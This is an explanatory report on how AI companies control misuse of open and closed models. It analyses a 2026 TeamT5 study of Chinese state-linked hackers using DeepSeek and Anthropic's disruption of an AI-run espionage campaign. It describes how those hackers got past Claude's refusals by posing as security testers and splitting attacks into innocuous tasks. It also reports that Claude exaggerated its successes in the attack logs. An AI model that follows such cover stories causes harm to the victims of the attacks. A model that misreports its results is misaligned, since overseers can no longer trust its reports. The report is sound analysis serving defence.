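# Misuse controls on DeepSeek and other open AI models: the August 2026 study of Chinese state-linked hackers

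## What are misuse controls, and where do they sit between a user and an AI model?

Misuse controls are measures AI companies take to stop people from using a model for harmful ends, such as fraud or breaking into computer networks. The press also calls them guardrails or usage controls. Some are built into the model through refusal training, in which the developer teaches it to decline harmful requests. The company that hosts the model on its servers applies the rest, called provider-side controls, which include account checks, automatic filters, logs, staff review and bans. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its models, and a downloaded copy can run on other computers without those provider-side controls.

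The users in this case are state-linked hacking groups, which researchers believe work for a government or with its backing, often to spy on foreign governments and companies. They typically start an intrusion by finding a target with a weak point. They then write exploit code (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) and move from the first machine to others on the same network. AI can help at each stage, and such groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In August 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 tied a rise in Chinese attacks to DeepSeek and other open models, as reported in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

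### Weights, inference and who holds the file

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, software runs the network on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The trained weights hold what the model has learned. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. The computer turns the user's words into numbers, passes them through the layers and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's help.

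Running an open model can take a lot of hardware. DeepSeek (2026), in the documentation for its V4 models, released in April 2026, lists 1.6 trillion parameters (in practice, weights) for the larger model, V4-Pro, and 285 billion for the smaller V4-Flash. The models use only 49 billion and 13 billion of these, respectively, for any one token. That reduces the arithmetic but doesn't save much memory, since the next token may use different ones. At one byte per weight, V4-Pro would take up about 1.6 terabytes, so it probably needs a server with many specialised chips rather than a laptop. Hobbyists can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. According to its distributor, one such compressed copy, 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, runs on a high-end personal computer without a cloud service.

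The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the model's weights, so users can reach it only through services the developer controls or licenses. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. News reports often call these models "open-source", but most of them come without the training code and data that a fully open release would include. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot then close it again.

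### One request, from account to ban

Many people and programs use a model through a hosted API (application programming interface), a service that runs the model on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet. Suppose a user asks one for a program that collects passwords from other people's computers. The user's machine sends the text and displays the reply, and nearly everything in between happens on the company's servers. Developers of the leading closed models combine training, automatic classifiers and enforcement of their usage rules, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Anthropic has described its version in enough detail to trace the request through it.

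The first control is the account. The provider decides what to ask of a new user and runs the checks on its own servers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups, and the company's help pages, under *Safeguards*, list identity verification and a Cyber Verification Program. When another firm builds a product on Claude, that firm keeps the customer accounts on its own systems. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises such firms to consider requiring sign-up, to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders, and to send Anthropic a scrambled identifier for each customer. The identifier is optional, and without it Anthropic may see thousands of people as a single business account.

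The request then meets an input filter, which the provider also runs on its servers. This is usually a classifier, an AI model used only to sort messages by whether they appear to break a rule. Anthropic runs several versions of Claude at once as classifiers, each tuned to one kind of violation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce malware, Anthropic can add instructions behind the scenes to steer the model's response, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the model from responding at all.

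Next the request reaches the main model, which the provider runs on its own hardware. The developer completed the model's refusal training before release. In one common method, people rate sample answers and the training process shifts the model's weights towards the kind of answer they preferred. In another, developers attack their own model and then train it to resist the attacks that succeeded. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

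A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests can fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Their figures came from AI developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest models. Better training will not remove another limit, which is that the coding skill that helps an attacker is also the skill that paying customers want. A developer who trains a model to refuse too broadly makes it less useful to those customers.

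The answer then passes through an output filter, which also runs on the provider's servers. The filter catches harmful replies to innocent-looking questions. For the password request, this is the last automatic check before anything reaches the user's screen.

The provider can also log each exchange and link it to the user's account. Logs matter because people can sometimes get harmful help by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and a filter that checks one message at a time may let every step through. To look for harmful cyber use, Anthropic summarises individual exchanges, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. This may reveal a suspicious pattern in a series of small coding questions that each look ordinary.

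The provider's staff make some decisions themselves, reviewing cases from records on the provider's systems. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated page, describes reviewers who audit the automated tools and rule on edge cases. If the staff or the software find a violation, the provider can warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. A ban works because the provider's servers stop responding to the account, and it changes nothing on the user's own computer.

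Refusal training is the only one of these steps that stays with the weights wherever they go. Tse and colleagues write that identity checks, limits on what passes through an API and oversight of deployment all require control of the interface between user and model, so only safety training continues to apply after the weights are released. Their account is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, releases open-weight models itself. But they are describing what the *developer* loses. Another company that hosts the model also controls an interface and can choose to run the same checks.

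### Three ways to reach an open-weight model

A user can send requests to the developer's own hosted API. For DeepSeek's models, these requests go to DeepSeek's servers and, according to DeepSeek's documentation, are subject to the company's terms of service. The host also decides which model answers. In September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September its servers would send every request for V4-Pro to a newer model, V4.1-Flash. API users would have no say in the change, but anyone with a downloaded copy of V4-Pro could keep using it.

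Another company can host the same weights. The chipmaker Nvidia, which did not develop V4-Pro, offers a version of it as a trial service. Nvidia's own trial terms govern the service, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. Requests go to the host, so DeepSeek may not see them and has no user account to close.

The remaining route is local running, where users download the weights and run them on hardware they own or rent. "Local" can include a rented machine in a distant data centre, as long as the user, not a model provider, operates the software that answers the requests. DeepSeek's API terms do not cover this use. The weights are released under the MIT License, a permissive licence that does not restrict what people use the model for.

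The table shows who could operate each control on each route, but not whether a given company does so.

| Control | Developer's own API | Another company's hosting | Local running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | Developer | Hosting company | No provider |
| Input and output filters | Developer | Hosting company | The user, if at all |
| Logs and human review | Developer | Hosting company | The user, if at all |
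| Refusal training | In the weights | In the weights, unless the host has altered them | In the weights, unless the user has altered them |

"Open-weight" means that people may download a model, but a particular user may still reach it through the developer's API. When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, it offered the model through its API and published the weights for download, as reported in The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Two people could have started using it that day, one through the API, where DeepSeek could see the requests, and the other on a downloaded copy, where it could not. A news story could accurately say that both were using an open-source Chinese model.

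Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, contrasts Claude and ChatGPT with open-weight models, which users can modify and run without a commercial provider. That contrast is accurate, but whether a given group of hackers ran a model themselves depends on convenience, cost and skill. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and adapting such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A state-linked group may well have both, but it may still prefer to pay a host a small fee per request, as most other customers do.

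On the hosted routes, a user can also send requests through a relay, an intermediary server that passes them on to the model and can hide who sent them. The host still receives the text of each request and can filter and log it, but the account and internet address it sees may belong to the relay.

### The agent framework is a separate program

A chatbot only returns text. To get a model to do things on a computer, people connect it to an agent framework, software that lets the model run commands and use tools. The framework sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The framework carries out the action, usually on the user's machine, and sends the result back to the model, which then proposes the next action. This can repeat many times with little human involvement.

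People can easily use one company's framework with another company's model. Claude Code is Anthropic's framework for programming work, and people normally use it with Claude. But DeepSeek's *Integrate with Claude Code* explains how to connect it to DeepSeek's API, and in its V4 release notes DeepSeek advertises the model's integration with Claude Code and two other agents, OpenClaw and OpenCode. This is ordinary practice outside hacking too. The University of California San Diego has its own model service, Triton AI, whose *Integrations* lists both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the tools that staff have tested with it. An investigator who finds traces of Claude Code on a hacker's server therefore knows which framework the hacker used, but needs other evidence to identify the model.

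Frameworks have their own safety features, which are easy to mistake for misuse controls. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's documentation states that Claude Code, the program on the user's machine, enforces the permission rules and the model does not. Users and their organisations configure those rules. In another mode, which the user also chooses, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges unsafe. These features protect users from an agent's mistakes on their computers. They do little against a user who wants a harmful action to go ahead, because that user can approve it.

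Inference can take place on a different machine from the framework. A hacker may run Claude Code on a private server, controlling every file and log there, while each round of the loop calls a hosted API. The host receives the instructions and any command results the framework includes. Over a long session, these can add up to a fairly detailed record of an attack in progress, which the host could read on its own servers.

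## What did the August 2026 study find, and how strong is its evidence?

TeamT5 reported that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI and using it to develop advanced malware. The firm also found that DeepSeek's models were popular with these hackers, partly because the models have few barriers to hacking requests. TeamT5 has direct evidence that the hackers used DeepSeek, in files from the hackers' own operations. The claim that attacks more than doubled was made public only as a single phrase, without supporting figures.

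Most of the coverage goes back to one Bloomberg News story from late August, so the number of headlines adds little to the evidence. NDTV ran the full text, Deccan Chronicle published it under Bloomberg's name on 25 August as *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), and other outlets summarised it. Bloomberg did not give the title of TeamT5's report or the period it covered. DeepSeek, China's Embassy in Washington and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

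TeamT5 specialises in threats to the Asia-Pacific region and provides research to governments, financial firms and technology companies. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, has studied cyberattacks and tracked hacking campaigns for more than ten years, according to his InfoconDB speaker profile. That experience makes the firm a credible judge of which group was behind an intrusion. But TeamT5, like most firms that publish counts of attacks, has a commercial interest in the threat looking serious.

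### Scripts, logs and three groups

NDTV reported that, in the months before the story appeared, TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. A script is a short program that automates a task, and a log is a record of what a program did. Such files can be much better evidence of AI use than traces on a victim's network, because a log may record the request and the model's answer. Investigators who find only the finished exploit may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

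TeamT5 described three groups that used or probably used DeepSeek. One, which it calls Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to create exploit code. Bloomberg did not report which flaws the code targeted or whether the hackers used it to break into anything.

Huapi, another group, used a Chinese AI model to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. The researchers said the model was "likely" DeepSeek. The study is fairly good evidence that Huapi used Chinese AI, but weaker evidence that the model was DeepSeek. The researchers acknowledged that they could not always identify the model in other cases.

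Teleboyi used DeepSeek to look for targets, collecting 1,000 IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and mapping a company's domains. Hackers have long been able to do this with ordinary scanning tools. DeepSeek probably saved Teleboyi some time, but this isn't evidence that the model gave the group a new ability.

Another security firm, Trend Micro, describes a similar use of AI in its *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026). Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group, used generative AI to improve a publicly available exploit so that it could scan for targets on a large scale. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and usually state-linked group that pursues its targets over a long period.) Trend Micro's finding makes it more likely that TeamT5 is right about how Chinese groups use AI, but it doesn't show how much their attacks increased. The three DeepSeek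 cases don't show this either, because Bloomberg gave no dates for them and did not report how many attacks each group carried out before and after it started using AI.

### "Very low cyber guardrails"

Li told Bloomberg that DeepSeek was the "AI of choice" for Chinese hackers because it was fairly powerful "with very low cyber guardrails". He said hackers also wanted Western models, but that those models had much stricter guardrails, which took a lot more effort to bypass. By his account, DeepSeek does have some guardrails, and determined hackers can get past the Western ones, as a group called Slime22 did when it used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company.

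Besides weak guardrails, the researchers said DeepSeek attracted hackers with its performance, ease of customisation and low running cost. They thought hackers avoided Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, because of its cost. Bloomberg's story doesn't separate the effect of the guardrails from the effect of the price.

Some coverage turned Li's comparison into a claim that DeepSeek has hardly any controls. Pérez Izquierdo (2026), in the Infobae article *DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping*, used "controles casi nulos" ("almost no controls") in the headline and called the safety controls "prácticamente inexistentes" ("practically non-existent") just before quoting Li's milder remark. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) used the phrase "limited safeguards", which is closer to Li's meaning.

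Someone could test the stronger version, which is a claim about the model itself, by sending DeepSeek a set of harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Bloomberg did not report that TeamT5 had run such a test. Li seems to have based his remark on what hackers choose to use, which is good evidence of their preferences but weaker evidence of how often DeepSeek refuses their requests.

Both of these articles also mixed TeamT5's findings with another firm's. CybersecAsia listed an operator known as knaithe among the groups TeamT5 had identified. Pérez Izquierdo traced that case to a July report by Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, but he presented the company as backing up TeamT5's report. A case study of one operator can support the claim that DeepSeek is useful to attackers, but it can't confirm a figure for all attacks by Chinese state-linked groups.

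It is also unclear whether Li meant refusal training or provider-side controls. Hackers could find DeepSeek permissive because the model seldom refuses requests or because the company seldom closes accounts. They could also be running a downloaded copy, with no host monitoring their use.

Bloomberg did not report that the hackers ran the weights on their own machines. Its story calls DeepSeek "open-source" and mentions customisation and the cost of running it, which could suggest that they did. But a hacker using a hosted API also has running costs, because they pay for each request, and can customise the model's behaviour to some extent through instructions and an agent framework. Logs from other intrusions provide more evidence, including those that the security firm Hunt.io found on servers in Hong Kong, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks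 on government and financial* (2026).

### More than doubled, from what?

Readers can't check the claim that attacks more than doubled from Bloomberg's report, which omits the number of attacks before and after and the length of the two periods. The rise could have been from four attacks to nine, for example, or from 1,000 to 2,100. The smaller rise could be due to chance, while the larger one would almost certainly reflect a real change in what the hackers were doing or in what TeamT5 could see.

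How fast the attacks grew also depends on the starting date. TeamT5 measured the increase from when the groups began delegating tasks to AI, which may have differed between groups. According to Anthropic, some Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code to attack 30 organisations in September 2025. If the groups in TeamT5's count started at about that time, their attacks doubled in less than a year, but if they started much earlier, the growth was slower and less unusual.

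Security firms also have no common definition of an attack. One firm may count every attempted break-in, while another may count a whole campaign as a single incident, even if it has dozens of victims. If AI let a group try the same exploit on ten times as many companies, the first firm's total would jump, but the second firm's might not change.

Firms can count only the attacks they know about, and this may have affected TeamT5's figure. The firm obtained scripts and logs from hackers' operations in recent months. If it had less of this material in earlier years, it would have found more attacks in 2026 even if the hackers had been no more active.

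AI may make such counts less reliable in future. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security firm Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that uses AI to expand its collection of malware. Bitdefender described seven families of remote access tools, which let an intruder control a computer from elsewhere. Analysts often identify an attacker by comparing the attack with earlier ones, and Uren expects this to become much harder if other groups also use AI to expand their malware. An analyst might then mistake one group for several, or blame a state-linked group for someone else's attack.

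### Other firms' counts

Several firms have published figures that are easier to interpret, although they cover different attackers and periods. The American firm CrowdStrike counts intrusions by groups linked to China, and NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* gives its result for 2025. The South Korean firm S2W tracks state-sponsored groups from North Korea, China and Russia, as Park (2026) reports in *State-sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5% in 1st half*. NSFOCUS's *2025 APT Annual Landscape Report* (2026) and Group-IB's *APAC Faces Rising Cyber Threats in an Evolving Global Risk Landscape* (2025) give broader counts of APT activity. *Cyber menu 2025*, from Estonia's state cybersecurity agency, RIA, mentions a figure Taiwan has announced for Chinese attacks on the island.

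| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamT5, in NDTV | Attacks by Chinese state-affiliated groups | Since the groups adopted AI; no dates given | More than doubled |
| CrowdStrike, in NTD | Targeted intrusions by China-linked groups | 2025 | Up 38% |
| S2W, in Park | Incidents involving state-sponsored groups | First half of 2026, against the six months before | Up 7.5% |
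| NSFOCUS | APT incidents | 2025 | Up 4% |
| Group-IB | APT attacks | 2023 to 2024 | Up 58% |
| Taiwan, in RIA | Chinese attacks on Taiwan | Announced in January 2025 | Doubled |

CrowdStrike's figure is the closest match because it covers only Chinese groups and a recent period. Attacks that grow by 38% a year increase by about 62% in eighteen months and double in a little over two years. So the two firms could be describing the same trend if TeamT5's comparison spans more than two years. If it spans only one year, TeamT5 saw attacks grow more than two and a half times as fast as CrowdStrike did, which could still be accurate for the Asia-Pacific region, where TeamT5 does most of its work.

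S2W's figures are harder to reconcile with a doubling. The firm counted 147 incidents in the second half of 2025, so a 7.5% rise brings the total for the first half of 2026 to about 158. North Korea accounted for 99 of them, up 13.8%, according to a partial repost of Park's article, ChinaTechNews.com's *sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5% in 1st half* (2026). If both percentages use the same starting period, North Korea's count rose by about 12, slightly more than the total increase, while the count for all other groups, including China's, fell from about 60 to about 59.

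Chinese incidents could have doubled within that total only if another country's had fallen steeply, but S2W linked the surge early in the year to greater activity by North Korea and Russia. Its count is small for six months of incidents worldwide, so it presumably leaves out many, and it would not include Chinese spying that nobody has made public. Still, it gives no sign of a sharp rise in Chinese attacks during the first half of 2026.

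The firms disagree about which countries attack most. ThreatBook (2026) analysed 15,205 incidents of all kinds across the Asia-Pacific region between June 2025 and June 2026, and named Russia and North Korea as the top perpetrators and China as the most frequent target. CrowdStrike attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies to hackers linked to China, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). Each firm mainly sees its own customers' networks and the regions where it works. TeamT5's count is probably skewed in the same way towards Taiwan and its neighbours, which Chinese groups attack often.

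### Did AI cause the rise?

Even if TeamT5's count is exactly right, it shows only that attacks increased after the groups adopted AI, and other counts were already rising steeply before then. Taiwan announced its doubling in January 2025, more than a year and a half before TeamT5's study, and Group-IB's 58% increase is from 2023 to 2024. If Chinese attacks were going to increase anyway, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole rise to AI.

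Politics may explain some of the increase in hacking. Trend Micro's review of the first half of 2026 describes the United States and China placing restrictions on each other's companies, including a Chinese ban on purchases from nearly 50 American defence contractors. Governments tend to want more intelligence about a rival when relations are bad, so they may give their hackers more targets. A group with more targets also has more reason to try AI, so the extra work may have led to the AI use rather than the other way round.

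Another CrowdStrike figure has the same weakness. In the foreword to its annual threat report, *2026年全球威胁报告* (2026), the company stated that "AI-enabled" adversaries had increased their attacks by 89% in 2025. The figure covers such attackers from any country. Ambitious and well-funded hackers are probably quicker than others to adopt new tools, and their attacks might have increased faster than average even without AI.

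A fairer test would compare groups that adopted AI with similar groups that did not, over the same months. There should be enough groups for this, since NSFOCUS found clear signs of AI use in only 11 of the 72 groups active in 2025, although some of the other 61 may have used it without leaving traces. If attacks by the adopters doubled while attacks by the rest stayed level, AI would be a much more likely explanation. Bloomberg did not report such a comparison from TeamT5.

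It is still plausible that AI contributed to the increase. Finding targets and writing exploits take skilled people time, and a group that hands some of this work to a model can use the time saved to attack more targets. TeamT5's logs record hackers delegating these tasks, but may not record how much time they saved or how they used it. Without that information, nobody can say how much of the increase came from AI.

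Even if AI caused most of the rise, not all of it could be attributed to DeepSeek, because the groups used a mix of open models and TeamT5 could not always tell which. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, omits this distinction. According to its AI-generated summary, hackers more than doubled their attacks "by integrating" DeepSeek, whereas Bloomberg had used the word "since" and applied it to AI in general. The summary also extended the claim to "independent hackers", although TeamT5's figure was for state-affiliated groups.

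## How do companies that host closed models detect and ban hackers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all look for hackers among the users of their models. Software flags suspicious activity, then investigators try to work out who is behind it and which other accounts the same people control. The companies ban those accounts, warn victims where they can, and share their findings with other firms and governments. They also use each case to improve the software, which should make similar activity easier to spot.

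### What gives a hacker away

The classifiers that screen individual requests also supply many of the leads. Some of OpenAI's newer classifiers use the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it handles a request, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), published ahead of a powerful new model called Astra. OpenAI also looks for misuse outside the live exchange, a practice it calls "offline detection". Google also uses classifiers for its Gemini models.

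Account data provides other clues, such as where a user connects from and how they pay. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote propaganda for social media. Their users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which can hide a user's location. Many ordinary people do both, so OpenAI also relied on what the users asked for. One group repeatedly used terms typical of China's public security system in its requests.

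Identifying the most dangerous hackers is harder. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled users employed about 16 different hacking techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small gap that Anthropic attributed to the model doing the technical work. Whether someone used Claude Code, the API or the chat window did not predict their risk level either. The best clue was the software users had built around the model, because high-risk users had set up theirs to carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input.

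Some investigations start with a tip from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud ring that OpenAI investigated after a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp. Outside evidence can also support a case already under way. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) says that when the company banned a group of Korean-language accounts that were developing malware, it found that their activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had reported.

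### From one account to a group of people

Closing accounts one at a time may achieve little, because users can open new ones. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic now uses metadata (information about the accounts and their traffic) to trace such accounts to an organisation, so it can act against all of them together.

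Investigators can learn a lot about the people involved. In the same report, Anthropic described a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in the city of Changsha, that had targeted roughly fifty organisations. It worked out that two of them were undergraduates at a university in the same province and identified their school within the university. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic did not explain how it learned this, but some of it presumably came from what the users had typed or uploaded.

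Investigators' access to conversations can also expose confidential code or personal details that innocent customers send to a model. Anthropic's investigators even saw material from people who had not chosen to use Claude. The company says that DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, and that these included working login details for a Russian government database. Investigators can't avoid such exposure entirely, because they need to read at least some conversations to tell an attack from authorised security testing, in which a firm pays people to try to break into its systems.

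After a ban, the company may pass details to the police, victims and competitors. Competitors need them because many attackers use more than one model and can carry on elsewhere if only one company acts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this use of multiple models as increasingly common. Hackers are also harder to identify and ban when they use stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, because their activity then appears under the name of a legitimate business.

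### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an unusually full account of one investigation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

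The hackers chose the targets and built a framework that divided each attack into small jobs for Claude. They told the model they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Many of the jobs looked harmless on their own, and Claude was not given their overall purpose. Claude looked for weak points in the targets' systems, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The hackers stepped in mainly to approve important moves, such as starting to exploit a weakness or deciding which data to take.

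Claude's refusal training did not stop the campaign because the cover story made each job look acceptable. The story could not hide the volume of work, though, and Anthropic wrote that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human hacker could work by hand. (Anthropic's public summary first said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day.)

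Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated how far the campaign had spread, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It could have closed the first accounts with little more than an alert and an account number, but to warn the victims it had to know who they were and what the hackers had done to them. It almost certainly needed the logs for this. Claude had worked inside the victims' networks, so the requests and results on Anthropic's servers recorded much of the attack.

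The investigators also had to check Claude's claims in the logs, because it often exaggerated its success. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a major discovery. If Anthropic had believed these claims, it might have told organisations that the hackers had broken in when they had not. This may be one reason why it confirmed only a handful of intrusions among some 30 targets.

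By the time Anthropic closed the group's Claude accounts, the hackers had already stolen data and created a hidden account that would let them back into a victim's system. There was also evidence that they had handed their access to other teams for longer operations. Closing the accounts stopped the hackers from using Claude, but it could not recover the data or shut those other teams out. Only the victims could do that, so warning them was at least as important as the bans.

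Anthropic did not publish a start date for the campaign, or separate what happened before detection from what happened during the ten-day investigation that followed. It did report how long some stages took. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and analyse a database. An attacker could therefore complete both stages in less than half a day, long before a ten-day investigation ended.

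The gap does not seem to have closed since. In a 2026 case, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, according to Anthropic. Investigators can cut short a weeks-long campaign, but they will often be too late to prevent a particular break-in. To prevent one, the provider needs software that recognises and blocks the attack as it happens. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping an early detection system.

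Nearly everything public about the campaign comes from Anthropic, since nobody else had the logs. MITRE, an American non-profit, has added the campaign to its widely used catalogue of hacking techniques and describes the group more cautiously, as a "likely China nexus espionage actor". But the entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent support.

### How many hackers do these companies catch?

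The most detailed public count covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The company found them through a mix of automatic safeguards and human investigation. It banned other accounts in that period, but counted only those it had enough information about to study the users' methods. About two thirds of the users, 560, had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one machine to others inside a network.

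The share of banned users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher also rose, from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Hackers may have become more ambitious as the models improved, and Anthropic may have got better at finding the serious ones. The data can't separate these two explanations.

OpenAI counts networks rather than accounts, and says it disrupted and reported more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The total is not comparable with Anthropic's figure because it includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking, and one network can have any number of accounts. OpenAI has continued to ban such groups, and the latest include Russian and Iranian propaganda operations (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

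Google offers fewer totals but can draw on a wider range of evidence. It owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's findings with evidence from Gemini. Google can therefore sometimes study an attack from the victim's side, even when the hacker used another company's model. In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Google thought it might have stopped a large-scale attack by finding the exploit first.

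None of these figures can show what share of hackers the companies catch, because nobody knows how many they miss.

### Keeping some customers out

Companies can also try to keep likely attackers from getting an account. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, and since September 2025 its terms have also excluded companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries. Without the ownership rule, a Chinese company could avoid the restriction by opening a subsidiary in, for example, Singapore.

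Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when its systems detect signs that an account operates from an unsupported country or belongs to an unauthorised reseller, and it bans those who fail. This is less intrusive than checking everyone's documents, but it works only if the company notices something wrong. Resellers in China create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access to them. Anthropic linked one network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, to the Chinese AI company Moonshot.

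Regional blocks therefore make access more expensive and less reliable for a determined group, but they don't cut it off, as the Changsha hackers' use of Claude shows. A state-linked group can pay a reseller for access. The blocks also shut out millions of people who have no connection to hacking, and those who follow the rules lose access completely.

### Letting defenders do more

Network defenders often need the same help as attackers. A security team may have to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a classifier that processes only the request can't distinguish the team from an attacker. Many defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

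OpenAI has responded by checking users' identities. In February 2026 it began a trial called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it described as "an identity and trust-based framework". By April it planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed verification checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

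In August OpenAI expanded a related programme, Daybreak, and gave it two levels. Daybreak Blue lets approved users work with general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters that usually run on OpenAI's servers. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse less often. In return, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), users must prove their identity, sign legal statements and accept monitoring, and since September individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in.

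OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced tasks, such as getting past a login check or combining several exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, compared with 2.0% with Daybreak Blue and 95.0% with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these tasks because the model's refusal training was still in place. The test covered only especially risky requests, so Blue may help much more with everyday work such as reviewing code or analysing malware.

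Vetting has drawbacks. An independent researcher or a small charity may find it harder than a large security company to prove that its work is legitimate. A criminal who steals or borrows an approved account also gets a model with fewer safeguards than the public version, which is probably why OpenAI asks for security keys.

### Holding back the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic was the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Selected organisations could use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software. By June, Anthropic was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

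Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, has the same hacking ability as Mythos when its safeguards are off, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic uses classifiers to keep the public from using that ability. They check every request, and if one seems too risky, a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and 5.2 work in much the same way. Users can see when the model switches, and some requests get no answer.

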